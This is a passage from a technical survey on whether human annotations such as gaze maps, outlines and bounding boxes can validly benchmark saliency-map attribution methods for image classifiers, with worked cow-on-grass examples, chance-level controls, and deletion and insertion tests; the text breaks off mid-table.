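In *HSI* (2022), Yang, Zheng and colleagues recorded gaze while people explained image labels. In a pilot study, 20 people looked freely at 160 photographs for five seconds each. In a later session, they saw each photograph again with a label and typed reasons why the label fitted. Their gaze was more concentrated on a few features the second time. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so familiarity with the pictures may explain some of the change.

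For the final dataset, the Human Saliency Benchmark, 62 people did the explanation task. A statistical analysis sorted them into 47 who scanned widely and 15 who focused on a few features. Two data scientists rated the written explanations, and people who scanned more widely tended to get higher ratings, so the team kept only the gaze data from the 47. The benchmark therefore records where people look while composing an explanation that specialists will approve of. They may have recognised the object, such as a zebra, much earlier and from different features.

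Eye tracking is expensive, so Yang and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the gaze maps. They ran it on 1,000 new ImageNet photographs and ranked three attribution methods against the predicted maps rather than recorded gaze.

| Dataset | What people had to do | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mohseni and colleagues | Circle the areas that explain the named object | 1,100 photographs, 10 workers each |
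| VQA-HAT | Sharpen as little as possible so that someone else could answer a question | 59,849 question–picture pairs |
| Clicktionary | Reveal parts until a partner names the object | About 290 photographs, 72 players |
| ClickMe | Paint the parts most informative for recognising the object | 196,499 photographs |
| SALICON | Look wherever they like | 20,000 photographs |
| Human Saliency Benchmark | Explain in writing why the label fits | 160 photographs, 62 viewers |

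### What agreement between annotators shows

Researchers check how well annotators agree, because a reference answer is of little use if it changes with every new annotator. For part of VQA-HAT, Das and colleagues collected three annotations for each question and picture, and the average rank correlation between them was 0.623. For Clicktionary, Linsley and colleagues repeatedly split the players into two random groups and compared the groups' average annotations. The rank correlations in the three experiments were 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85.

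It would be a mistake to conclude that Clicktionary players agree more than VQA-HAT workers. The VQA-HAT figure compares individuals, whereas the Clicktionary figures compare averages, in which individual quirks cancel out. A standard formula gives the correlation between two averages of $n$ annotations each, if single annotations correlate at $r$:

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

The 46 players in the first Clicktionary experiment formed 23 pairs, so each half contained 11 or 12 annotations. With $n = 11$, single annotations that correlate at only 0.40 would give averages that correlate at 0.88. The formula applies to ordinary correlations and not strictly to rank correlations, but it shows that averages can correlate at 0.88 even when individual annotations differ considerably.

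Pairs disagreed to some extent. Annotations from pairs who needed few patches looked different from those of pairs who needed many, and had sharper peaks. Averaging can also create an annotation that nobody gave. If half the teachers reveal a cow's horns and the other half its udder, the average highlights both.

How much annotators agree depends heavily on the instruction. People asked to trace a cow's outline will agree almost perfectly because the task has a definite answer. They will agree less on which parts explain the label "cow", although that question is closer to what a researcher wants to know. Choosing the annotation method with the highest agreement would therefore favour outlines, which don't show why people call the animal a cow.

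None of these figures depends on the classifier, so researchers could calculate them all before training it. High agreement makes a benchmark repeatable, but it can't show that the people marked what the classifier used.

### Do the marks predict what people think of a map?

Mohseni and colleagues compared their annotations with two alternatives, the object's outline and people's direct ratings of saliency maps. They made Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs, using the classifier VGG-19. They scored each map against the workers' loops or the outline by subtracting the average pixel-by-pixel difference from one. Another 200 online workers rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how good the AI was at explaining the animal in the picture.

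The maps' scores against the loops and their scores against the outlines had a correlation of 0.896, partly because the researchers had already cut the loops to fit the outlines. Both sets of scores correlated much less with people's ratings of the maps. The correlation was 0.428 for the loops and 0.268 for the outlines, so they account for about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings.

Some of the remainder came from the raters' habits. They penalized maps more for missing part of the animal than for highlighting background. When a picture contained several animals and the map covered only one, the map could score below 0.3 against both references, yet no one gave any map fewer than 3 points out of 10. Raters also rated the blocky maps from LIME, an attribution method that highlights whole segments, lower than the smooth maps from Grad-CAM.

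A better match with ratings makes the loops a better measure of plausibility, but the study did not test whether VGG-19 had used the regions in question. Mohseni and colleagues say that they assume the maps are already faithful and that their benchmark is not meant to measure fidelity to the model. Using it to find the most faithful attribution method would therefore be circular.

### Four scores and a worked example

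A saliency map has a value in every cell, while an outline only separates inside from outside. Researchers compare the two in several ways. Let $S_i$ be the map's value in cell $i$ and $A$ the set of cells that people marked.

In **the pointing game**, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued cell lies in $A$. The score for a dataset is the share of images with a hit. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) reports a large-scale test of this kind. The game is simple and needs no settings, but it depends on a single cell of each map.

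**Relevance mass** is the share of the map's total positive value that lies inside the marked region:

$$\text{relevance mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} S_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

**Intersection over union** first turns the map into a region $B$, by keeping only cells above some threshold. It then divides the number of cells in both regions by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

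Suppose the cow photograph is divided into a grid of 10 by 10 cells, the cow fills 20 of them, and half of the map's total value lies on the cow. The relevance mass is then 0.5. The 20 cells with the highest values form a second region. If 12 of them fall on the cow, this region and the cow together cover $20 + 20 - 12 = 28$ cells, so the intersection over union is $12/28$, or 0.43. The pointing game gives 1 if the highest-valued cell is on the cow and 0 otherwise.

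The score depends heavily on the threshold. If the researcher keeps the top 40 cells, even a map that ranks all 20 cow cells first scores only $20/40 = 0.5$. If the researcher keeps the top 10, the same map again scores 0.5, because half the cow is missing. An attribution method can therefore lose points for highlighting a region of the wrong size.

Some studies score the comparison with two numbers. Precision is the share of the highlighted region that people marked, and recall is the share of the marked region that the map highlights. Mohseni and Ragan report a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58 for LIME maps of the Inception classifier. They take the low precision to mean that LIME highlighted irrelevant regions, but Inception may have used regions that were irrelevant to the ten annotators.

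**Rank correlation** suits annotations that have degrees, such as those from ClickMe or VQA-HAT. The researcher ranks all $n$ cells by their value in the map and again by their value in the annotation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$ and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If people rank five parts of the picture in the order head, legs, body, ear tag, grass, and the map ranks them body, head, legs, grass, tag, the ranks differ by 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. The squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. Das and colleagues chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how sharply peaked or spread out a map is, as long as the order of its cells stays the same. The drawback is that the order of unimportant cells counts too. In most photographs of a single cow, much of the ranking is just the order of different patches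 of grass and sky.

### A current benchmark: Saliency-Bench

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combines eight datasets in one format so that researchers can test attribution methods on all of them with the same software.

| Task | Images | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 5,000 | People marked regions |
| Natural or urban scene | 5,000 | People marked regions |
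| Lung nodule or none | 5,250 | Radiologists marked nodules |
| Pancreatic tumour or none | 361 | A medical student marked tumours, a radiologist revised them |
| Forbidden item in X-rayed luggage | 17,654 | Boxes from security inspectors |
| Breed of pet | 7,390 | Outline of the animal |
| Human action | 11,511 | Outline of the foreground |
| Everyday object | 4,318 | Outline of the object |

For the last three, the benchmark uses outlines as proxies for human explanations, on the grounds that an annotator would probably point to the same area. The outline of a whole dog is a particularly odd explanation of its breed, because pointing to the entire dog doesn't explain why it is a beagle and not a basset hound.

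In medical references, a radiologist marks where the disease is, such as a nodule, and the disease is also the reason for the image's label. *Saliency-Bench* gives the example that a model diagnosing cancer should focus on the lesion and not on artefacts. This is a sensible requirement for a model, but a low score may mean either that the model failed to meet it or that the saliency map does not accurately show what the model did.

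The benchmark scores six attribution methods on intersection over union and the pointing game, and includes one test of the model itself. A method can rank high on one of the two localisation scores and low on the other. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. On the man-or-woman task with the ResNet-18 classifier, it had the highest intersection over union of the six methods (0.344) and the lowest pointing score (0.214). Its highlighted region overlapped comparatively well with what people marked, but its highest point usually lay outside the area people marked.

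The scores also vary widely between datasets. With the same classifier, Grad-CAM's pointing score was 0.70 for forbidden items and 0.22 for everyday objects, but its intersection over union was 0.12 for forbidden items and 0.50 for everyday objects. Neither pair of scores shows which task Grad-CAM did better on, because it is unclear what a useless map would have scored on each.

### What would a useless map score?

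The chance level is the localisation score of a map that carries no information about the image. An obvious estimate is based on the size of the annotated area. If the cow fills 20 of 100 cells, a cell picked at random lands on it 20% of the time, so the chance level of the pointing game would be 0.2. An even map would also have a relevance mass of 0.2. The chance level for intersection over union is lower, because 20 random cells would include 4 cow cells on average, which gives $4/36$, or 0.11.

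Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a map can score well by highlighting the centre, whatever the picture shows. None of these estimates account for this, because they all assume that a map without information is equally likely to highlight any part of the picture. Suppose a fixed blob covers the 20 most central cells of every picture, and 14 of them fall on the cow. Its intersection over union is $14/26$, or 0.54. That is higher than the 0.43 scored by the map in the worked example, which looked far better than chance.

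In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in videos of people handling objects. They used 4,645 frames with boxes around the hands and objects to compare four attribution methods with two controls, one random and the other a fixed map centred on the middle of the frame.

| Map | Pointing game | Intersection over union | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
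| Centre control | 0.70 | 0.32 | – |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and Integrated Gradients show no advantage over the centre control in the first two columns, and the best method is only 0.03 ahead of it on intersection over union, although all four methods look successful against the random control. A map made without using the video could score 0.70 on the pointing game, whereas the area of the boxes would suggest a chance level of a little under one half.

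The Layer-CAM and Integrated Gradients maps did contain information about what the model relied on, although comparing them with the boxes could not show this. Trędowicz and colleagues also tested the model by uncovering and removing the highlighted patches in order and tracking its output. On this dataset, Layer-CAM scored 0.28 and Integrated Gradients 0.21, against 0.10 for the centre control.

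Annotations from people who are free to mark anything are also biased towards the centre of the image. In VQA-HAT, people's annotations had a rank correlation of only 0.623 with each other, and a synthetic map with its peak in the centre had a correlation of 0.458 with them. A program that predicts where people look when they have no task had a correlation of 0.497 with people's annotations, without access to the question. The best question-answering model reached 0.264.

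Das and colleagues then removed every annotation that correlated positively with the central map. On the rest, the gaze program's score fell to −0.063 and the best model's to 0.114, reversing their order. This correction is harsh because it keeps only cases in which a central map must fail. But the reversal shows that the original ranking depended on where in the frame people tended to place their marks.

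A centre control takes little work to add. *There is More to Attention* uses one for its tests on the model, made by enlarging a 7 by 7 grid that is empty except for the middle cell. It reports none for its comparisons with gaze, which need one just as much because gaze also gathers in the middle. An alternative is to score each map against the annotation of a different photograph, which also detects any other pattern that maps and annotations share across photographs. A study of heart ultrasound, discussed later, measured its chance level instead of inferring it from the area.

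If a saliency map beats every control, such as a random map or a fixed central blob, we can conclude only that it carries information about where the marked region is in that particular picture. Many published scores do not support even this conclusion. For example, the results tables in *Saliency-Bench* include neither a random map nor a central one, so Grad-CAM's pointing score of 0.22 on everyday objects may be above or below the score of a fixed blob.

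## What does a mismatch between a saliency map and a human annotation show?

Suppose a benchmark includes proper controls, and a saliency map for the cow photograph still scores no better than a blob in the centre. The usual conclusion is that the attribution method performed badly. But the score compares the map only with what people marked, and nobody has checked either of them against the classifier. The case against treating human annotations as ground truth runs as follows:

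1. A localisation score is high if a map's values lie inside the region people marked, and low if they lie outside it.
2. A faithful map highlights whatever the classifier relied on, wherever that is in the picture.
3. A classifier can name an object correctly while relying partly or wholly on things outside the marked region.
4. So a faithful map can get a low score.
5. A map can match the marked region for reasons that have nothing to do with the classifier.
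6. So an unfaithful map can get a high score.
7. The score on its own therefore doesn't show whether a map is faithful.

Steps 1 and 2 are just definitions. The program that outlines any cow is an example of step 5. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute step 3, most realistically by showing that the classifier being tested does not behave this way.

### Three explanations for a low score

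If a map of the cow photograph lies mostly on the grass, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The map misreports the classifier, which in fact relied on the cow.
- The map is right. The classifier relied on the grass, which people neither marked nor used.
- The map is right, and people use the grass too, but they left it out of the annotation.

If the saliency map misrepresents what the classifier relies on, that is a reason to drop the attribution method. If the classifier depends on grass, it needs retraining, and if the annotation is incomplete, it needs replacing. The score is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which remedy is needed.

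*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) credits a 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues with observing that nobody can tell whether a wrong-looking heatmap comes from the attribution method or from the network. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out that researchers who score explanations by their similarity to human ones do not check whether the model and the people solve the task in the same way. If they solve it differently, the researchers blame the explanation for the mismatch. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), closer inspection doesn't help, because a failed explanation can look identical to one that correctly exposes a fault in the model.

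A map can also score low because the classifier uses less of the object than people marked. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that needs only the face, although the outline covers the whole body. If the cow fills 20 cells of the grid and the classifier relies on the four that make up the head, a perfectly faithful map has an intersection over union of $4/20 = 0.2$, even though all of it lies on the cow.

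### A classifier that counts both cow and grass

A classifier might give a picture 2 points if it contains a cow and 3 points if it contains grass, so a photograph of a cow on grass gets 5 points. Covering the cow removes 2 points and covering the grass removes 3, whichever is covered first, so definitions of importance that usually differ give the same result here. A faithful map puts 40% of its mass on the cow and 60% on the grass.

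Scored against the cow's outline, this map has a relevance mass of 0.4. A map that merely traces the outline scores 1.0, although it leaves out the larger part of the classifier's evidence. A second classifier gives 5 points for a cow and ignores grass:

| Classifier | Map | Relevance mass | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for cow, 3 for grass | 40% on cow, 60% on grass | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 for cow, 3 for grass | Traces the cow | 1.0 | No |
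| 5 for cow | 40% on cow, 60% on grass | 0.4 | No |
| 5 for cow | Traces the cow | 1.0 | Yes |

Swapping one classifier for the other reverses every answer in the last column but doesn't change any score. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that an attribution method can therefore score higher just by favouring the foreground, regardless of what the model does.

Other localisation scores are more erratic, because they can change even when the classifier gives the cow the same weight. Suppose the 60% on the grass is spread evenly over the 80 cells outside the cow. Each of those cells then holds 0.75% of the total, and each cow cell holds 2%. The highest cell is on the cow and the top 20 cells are exactly the cow, so the map gets a perfect score on both the pointing game and intersection over union. If the 60% instead comes from a single patch of 20 grass cells,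 each of them holds 3%, and the map scores zero on both.

### Early cases of reliance on surroundings

Beery and colleagues' 2018 pictures of cows on beaches are the best-known illustration of step 3, but three pictures cannot show how common the problem is. Their main experiment used motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten cameras, then tested it on photographs those cameras took on other days and on photographs from nine new cameras. It mislabelled 19% of the photographs from the familiar cameras and 41% of those from the new ones.

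The background explains only part of this. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, which is still more than twice as high. The new sites also had different lighting, for example. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier had learned things specific to the familiar sites, but it doesn't show where in a picture those things were.

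In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) traced a mismatch to a specific feature of the images. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. The study compared a neural network with an older classifier based on hand-built image statistics, both trained on PASCAL VOC. Both recognised horses well. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but in some pictures the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text credited the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried these previously unnoticed tags.

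The corner heatmap correctly showed that the older classifier relied on the tag, but it would have scored close to zero against an outline of the horse, and a benchmark would have counted this against the attribution method. The heatmap alone could not establish this reliance, but Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing images, which is a form of ablation. When they cut out the tag, the older classifier's confidence in "horse" dropped sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

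The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that software had added at the edges of the pictures to make them square. The team overlooked this fault when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups.

### Do current models still do this?

More recent classifiers are less easily misled by a tag, but they still use context. In a 2026 study, Bersch and colleagues found that models can often name an object that is no longer in the picture. They also pasted objects onto backgrounds that matched them less and less. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst, and the decline occurred in all 35 models.

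Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, looked for the places in individual pictures that caused such effects. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, 196 in this case, and can still run if some are missing. The team removed one patch at a time, without painting anything in its place, and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell:

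$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the confidence with all patches present and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is the confidence without patch $k$. They then divided the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch was outside the box.

The three models tested had the same architecture but different training, and the test used only ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for the model with conventional training, 0.68 for a second and 0.35 for a third, called DINO. So the most influential patch was usually on the object, but how much the surroundings mattered depended on the training. A faithful attribution method would therefore get different localisation scores on the three models, even with the same pictures and boxes.

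For some kinds of object, the models relied more on the surroundings than on the object itself. The average ratios for ping-pong balls and ice hockey pucks were above 3 in all three models. Kang and colleagues examined several hundred pictures with high ratios and found that the models had often responded to a watermark, or to the people in a sports photograph instead of the ball. Removing patches one at a time can miss evidence that appears twice in a picture, so the method may also overlook some reliance on context.

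### When the annotation is at fault

Some of the high ratios came from bad boxes. In one ImageNet photograph of rapeseed, the box surrounds a few plants, and in another it surrounds the whole field. A map that highlights the whole field would look wrong in the first picture and right in the second. In 11,221 of the roughly 50,000 pictures, the box covers more than 160 of the 196 patches, so even a uniform map has a relevance mass of at least 0.82.

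Kang and colleagues count reliance on anything outside the box as a sign of a spurious cue, though they concede that the box is only a proxy. But people may also need the surroundings to recognise an object. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), people recognised more objects, especially small ones, when the objects appeared in their normal surroundings than when they appeared alone. When small objects broke the rules of the scene, for example by floating in the air, people did worse than with no scene at all. A person who sees a tiny white dot above a green table probably recognises it as a ping-pong ball partly because of the table. A box around the dot leaves out the table, and a model that uses the table may be doing the same as the person.

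When a saliency map and a human annotation differ, it is hard to tell whether the model used an odd cue or the annotation left out a good one, even if we are sure the map is right. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that correctly answered a question about a sports picture. Its saliency map highlighted the surface and lines of the court, whereas people had looked at the players. *GLIMPSE* concludes that the model had found a different but equally good cue. That is plausible, but we would also expect a correct answer if the model had used the players and the map was wrong.

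### Changing the model while keeping the method

If a localisation score depends on the model as well as the attribution method, changing only the model should change the score. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) tested this on chest X-rays in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*. They were responding to Saporta and colleagues (2022), who had found in a benchmark that Grad-CAM and similar methods agreed poorly with radiologists' outlines, and had concluded that such methods were too unreliable for medical images.

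Baniecki and colleagues trained a network to recognise lung conditions, then trained two further versions of it with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong diagnoses. The second is the squared difference between the saliency map and the radiologist's outline, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The team trained one version with the original outlines, which pushed the map onto the diseased area, and another with inverted outlines, which pushed the map off it. They then scored Grad-CAM on X-rays they had not used for this training. AUC measures how well the network separates patients with and without the condition (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), and the hit rate is the result of the pointing game.

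| Condition | Version of the network | AUC | Grad-CAM hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | Map pushed onto the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | Map pushed off the outline | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged central chest | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged central chest | Map pushed onto the outline | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged central chest | Map pushed off the outline | 0.87 | 0.00 |

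Grad-CAM produced both the 0.93 and the 0.00 hit rate, on the same X-rays and with the same outlines. Someone who saw only the hit rates would think they came from an excellent attribution method and a useless one. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of this kind mainly evaluate the model.

Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the score evaluates the model and the method together. The extra training may have changed what the network relied on, in which case the scores describe the network, or it may have changed only where Grad-CAM puts its highlights. Baniecki and colleagues note that training can alter an explanation without loss of accuracy. If only the highlights moved, Grad-CAM's maps were wrong for at least one version of the network, and the hit rates don't show which version. Either way, the low scores in Saporta and colleagues' benchmark are not enough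 to conclude that the attribution methods are faulty.

The effect is also weaker for other methods. In a larger test, Baniecki and colleagues combined three network designs with four attribution methods, none of them Grad-CAM. The difference in relevance mass between the two versions was below 0.1 in 20 of the 23 combinations they report, and at most 0.17. Relevance mass and hit rate are different measures, but the change in Grad-CAM's hit rate looks extreme by comparison.

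### A rise in the score

Researchers sometimes change how they train a model and cite a closer fit between its saliency maps and human annotations as evidence that the maps have improved. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) examines one such technique on brain scans showing three types of tumour. The technique rewards a network when its Grad-CAM map changes in the same way as the scan, for example by flipping when the software flips the scan. The training did not use the radiologists' tumour outlines, so the network could not learn to copy them.

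With the technique, the pointing game rose from 27% to 36% and relevance mass from 11% to 18%. The team also ran three tests that alter the scan and track the network's output, of which one favoured the new network, one favoured the ordinary network and one was a tie. So the maps moved closer to the tumours but did not become consistently better guides to what the network used. The study covers one dataset and one network design, but *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar. Networks trained to withstand noise produced maps that look more sensible, but were not generally more explainable on the paper's own test.

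Akter and colleagues' results for pituitary tumours are an example of a low score that nobody can interpret. Both networks classified about 95% of these scans correctly, but the highest point of the map was on the tumour in only 7% of cases for one network and 13% for the other. Grad-CAM may have misplaced the evidence the networks used, or the networks may have recognised the tumour type from something other than the tumour. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know which, but earlier work had shown that the second is possible in the same dataset, using the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice.

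### "Why a dog?" and "Why this breed?"

Even when a classifier relies only on the object, a single annotation may not be enough to judge its saliency maps. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that "Why husky?", "Why dog?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions about the same picture. Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. The three questions need different maps, and most attribution methods answer only "Why husky?"

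Suppose that, in a simple classifier, the legs in the cow photograph add 3 points to the score for "cow" and 3 to the score for "horse", while the horns add 1 point to "cow" and nothing to "horse". A map for the question "Why cow?" puts 75% of its relevance on the legs and 25% on the horns. A map for "Why cow and not horse?" is based on the difference between the two scores. The legs contribute $3 - 3 = 0$ to that difference and the horns $1 - 0 = 1$, so all the relevance is on the horns. If an annotator has marked the horns, the first map has a relevance mass of 0.25 and the second 1.0, but both are faithful.

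Elisha and colleagues want users to get saliency maps that fit their questions, and they propose four tests on the model, each suited to a different type of question. One test covers the highlighted pixels in steps and tracks the gap between the probabilities of two classes, such as "sports car" and "convertible". They do not discuss annotators, but the distinction between types of question applies to annotations too. An annotator may have different alternatives in mind from those the saliency map is meant to distinguish, in which case a mismatch shows only that the map and the annotation concern different questions.

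### When can an annotation test a map?

The best defence of human annotations is that if researchers know a model relies on the marked region, a map that highlights something else must be wrong. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) states that its localisation score assumes the model uses the marked region. Most benchmarks make the same assumption without stating it.

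Suppose a share $r$ of the model's evidence comes from the marked region, and a map puts a share $m$ of its mass there. Then at least

$$|m - r|$$

of the map's mass is in the wrong place. For the classifier that uses only the cow, $r = 1$, so a map with 40% on the cow has misplaced at least 60% of its mass. For the cow-and-grass classifier, $r = 0.4$, and the map that traces the outline has misplaced at least 60%. The annotation is useful in both cases, but only because we know $r$. A higher score is a better score only if $r$ is 1.

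Benchmarks usually compare several attribution methods on the same model and pictures, so differences between models can't account for differences in score. But the comparison can still reward the wrong method: on the cow-and-grass classifier, the map that traces the cow's outline beats the faithful one every time. Current classifiers mostly rely on the object, so a map that lies almost entirely on the background of an ordinary photograph is suspicious. However, benchmarks rank methods by much smaller differences, and we can't tell from this general tendency whether 70% or 90% of a map should lie on the object.

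To establish the condition, researchers need two results about the model:

- When they keep the marked region and replace everything else with unrelated backgrounds, the output hardly changes.
- When they remove the marked region and fill the gap, the output falls to the level it would have for a picture without the object.

Both tests are necessary. The earlier classifier, whose score is the larger of its evidence from the cow (5.1) and from the grass (5.0), passes the first test but fails the second, because its score is still 5.0 without the cow. Bersch and colleagues ran both kinds of test, and the average ImageNet classifier did not fully pass either. A benchmark could keep only the pictures on which a given model passes both.

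The results must also come from the model and pictures in question. Kang and colleagues' three models differed even though they shared an architecture, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that one classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the source tag in upright pictures, and by the source tag in wide pictures. If people marked only part of the object, such as the head, researchers must also compare the head with the rest of the body. As with any ablation, the edits themselves can disturb the model. Alternatively, researchers can plant the cue themselves, so they know in advance what the model uses.

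The two tests show only that the model's evidence lies somewhere within the marked region. Comparing a saliency map with the annotation can then reveal an error if the map highlights an area outside that region, but not if it highlights the cow's hind legs when the model used the head.

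## Can tests on the model replace human judgement?

A model-sensitivity test changes the image or the model and checks whether the output, or the saliency map, changes as it should, so nobody has to mark the important parts of the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such tests because a classifier may rely on things that people would not mark, such as the road under a car.

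### Deletion and insertion

Both tests use the saliency map to rank the pixels from most to least important. The deletion test goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph and record the probability of the class it predicts.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value and record the new probability.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left of the photograph.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

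If the map has found what the classifier relied on, the probability collapses early and the area is small. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so here a large area is better. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the area as an average over the $N$ steps:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(I^{(k)}\big)$$

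Here $I^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ steps and $f$ is the probability of the class.

Suppose a classifier gives the cow photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cow". The grass contributes 0.5 of this, the head 0.3, the body 0.1 and the sky nothing. One map ranks the parts in that order, and another puts the whole cow first:

| Order of the parts | Probability during deletion | Deletion area | Probability during insertion | Insertion area |
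|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, head, body, sky | 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.775 |
| Head, body, grass, sky | 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.275 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.625 |

The map that ranks the cow highest would score better against an outline of the cow, but it does worse than the other map on both tests. This is the correct result, because this classifier doesn't rely on the cow. If it did, the map that ranks the cow highest would do better on both tests.

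The two areas depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives the grass 99% of the total saliency and one that gives it 51% get the same result if they rank the pixels identically, so neither test checks the amounts.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to promote their own attribution method, RISE. It covers the photograph with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. This is nearly the Bubbles procedure, with a classifier in place of the human viewer. On ImageNet with the classifier ResNet-50, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on both tests, with a deletion area of 0.108 against 0.123 and an insertion area of 0.727 against 0.677. RISE may have an advantage here because it hides parts of the picture, as the tests do. Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion areas.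 Its results on those two tests show that the training worked, but they are not independent evidence that the maps are faithful.

### When either the head or the body is enough

Suppose another classifier gives "cow" a probability of 1 if the head or the body is visible, and 0 if neither is. Covering only the head or only the body doesn't change the probability, because the other part is still visible. An occlusion map made from these single removals would be blank, as if the classifier used neither part. But covering both lowers the probability to 0.

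Each measurement is correct. The mistake is to conclude from "removing the head alone changes nothing" that the head is unimportant. Deletion and insertion partly avoid this mistake because they remove or restore parts cumulatively, but redundant evidence affects them too:

| Order of the parts | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass, sky | 0.25 | 1.00 |
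| Head, grass, sky, body | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Grass, sky, head, body | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The map that ranks the head first and the body last has a perfect insertion area and the worst possible deletion area. Its insertion area is the same as that of the map that ranks both parts of the cow at the top, and its deletion area is the same as that of the map that puts grass and sky first. Whether the map is good depends on whether the user wants some evidence that is enough for the answer or all the evidence that would have to be removed to change it.

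The two tests can also rank methods differently on real photographs. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that maps that pick out important regions sharply score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion, because the extra pixels add secondary information to an almost empty picture. RISE did best on insertion and the paper's own method did best on deletion. The paper argues that deletion is the better test because its early steps stay close to the original photograph.

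### What to put in the gap

Any test that removes pixels has to replace them with something. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that the replacement can create evidence as well as destroy it. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch of a photograph as a balloon if it appears on a plain background. They therefore used a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

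As with occlusion maps, the filling can also lower the output simply by making the picture unlike the training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Losing the pixels therefore lowered accuracy by only about 13 percentage points when the network had been trained on such pictures, so most of the original network's drop came from its unfamiliarity with them.

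*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* examined how the choice of filling affects a medical model. The team trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They had 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and kept 116 for testing. They then ran the deletion test on saliency maps from seven methods, removing 5% of the patches at a time in four ways. Three of these replaced a patch with black, white or the lowest brightness in the scan. The black and white values lay outside the range of the real scans. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's computation, so it needs no replacement.

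| Map | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
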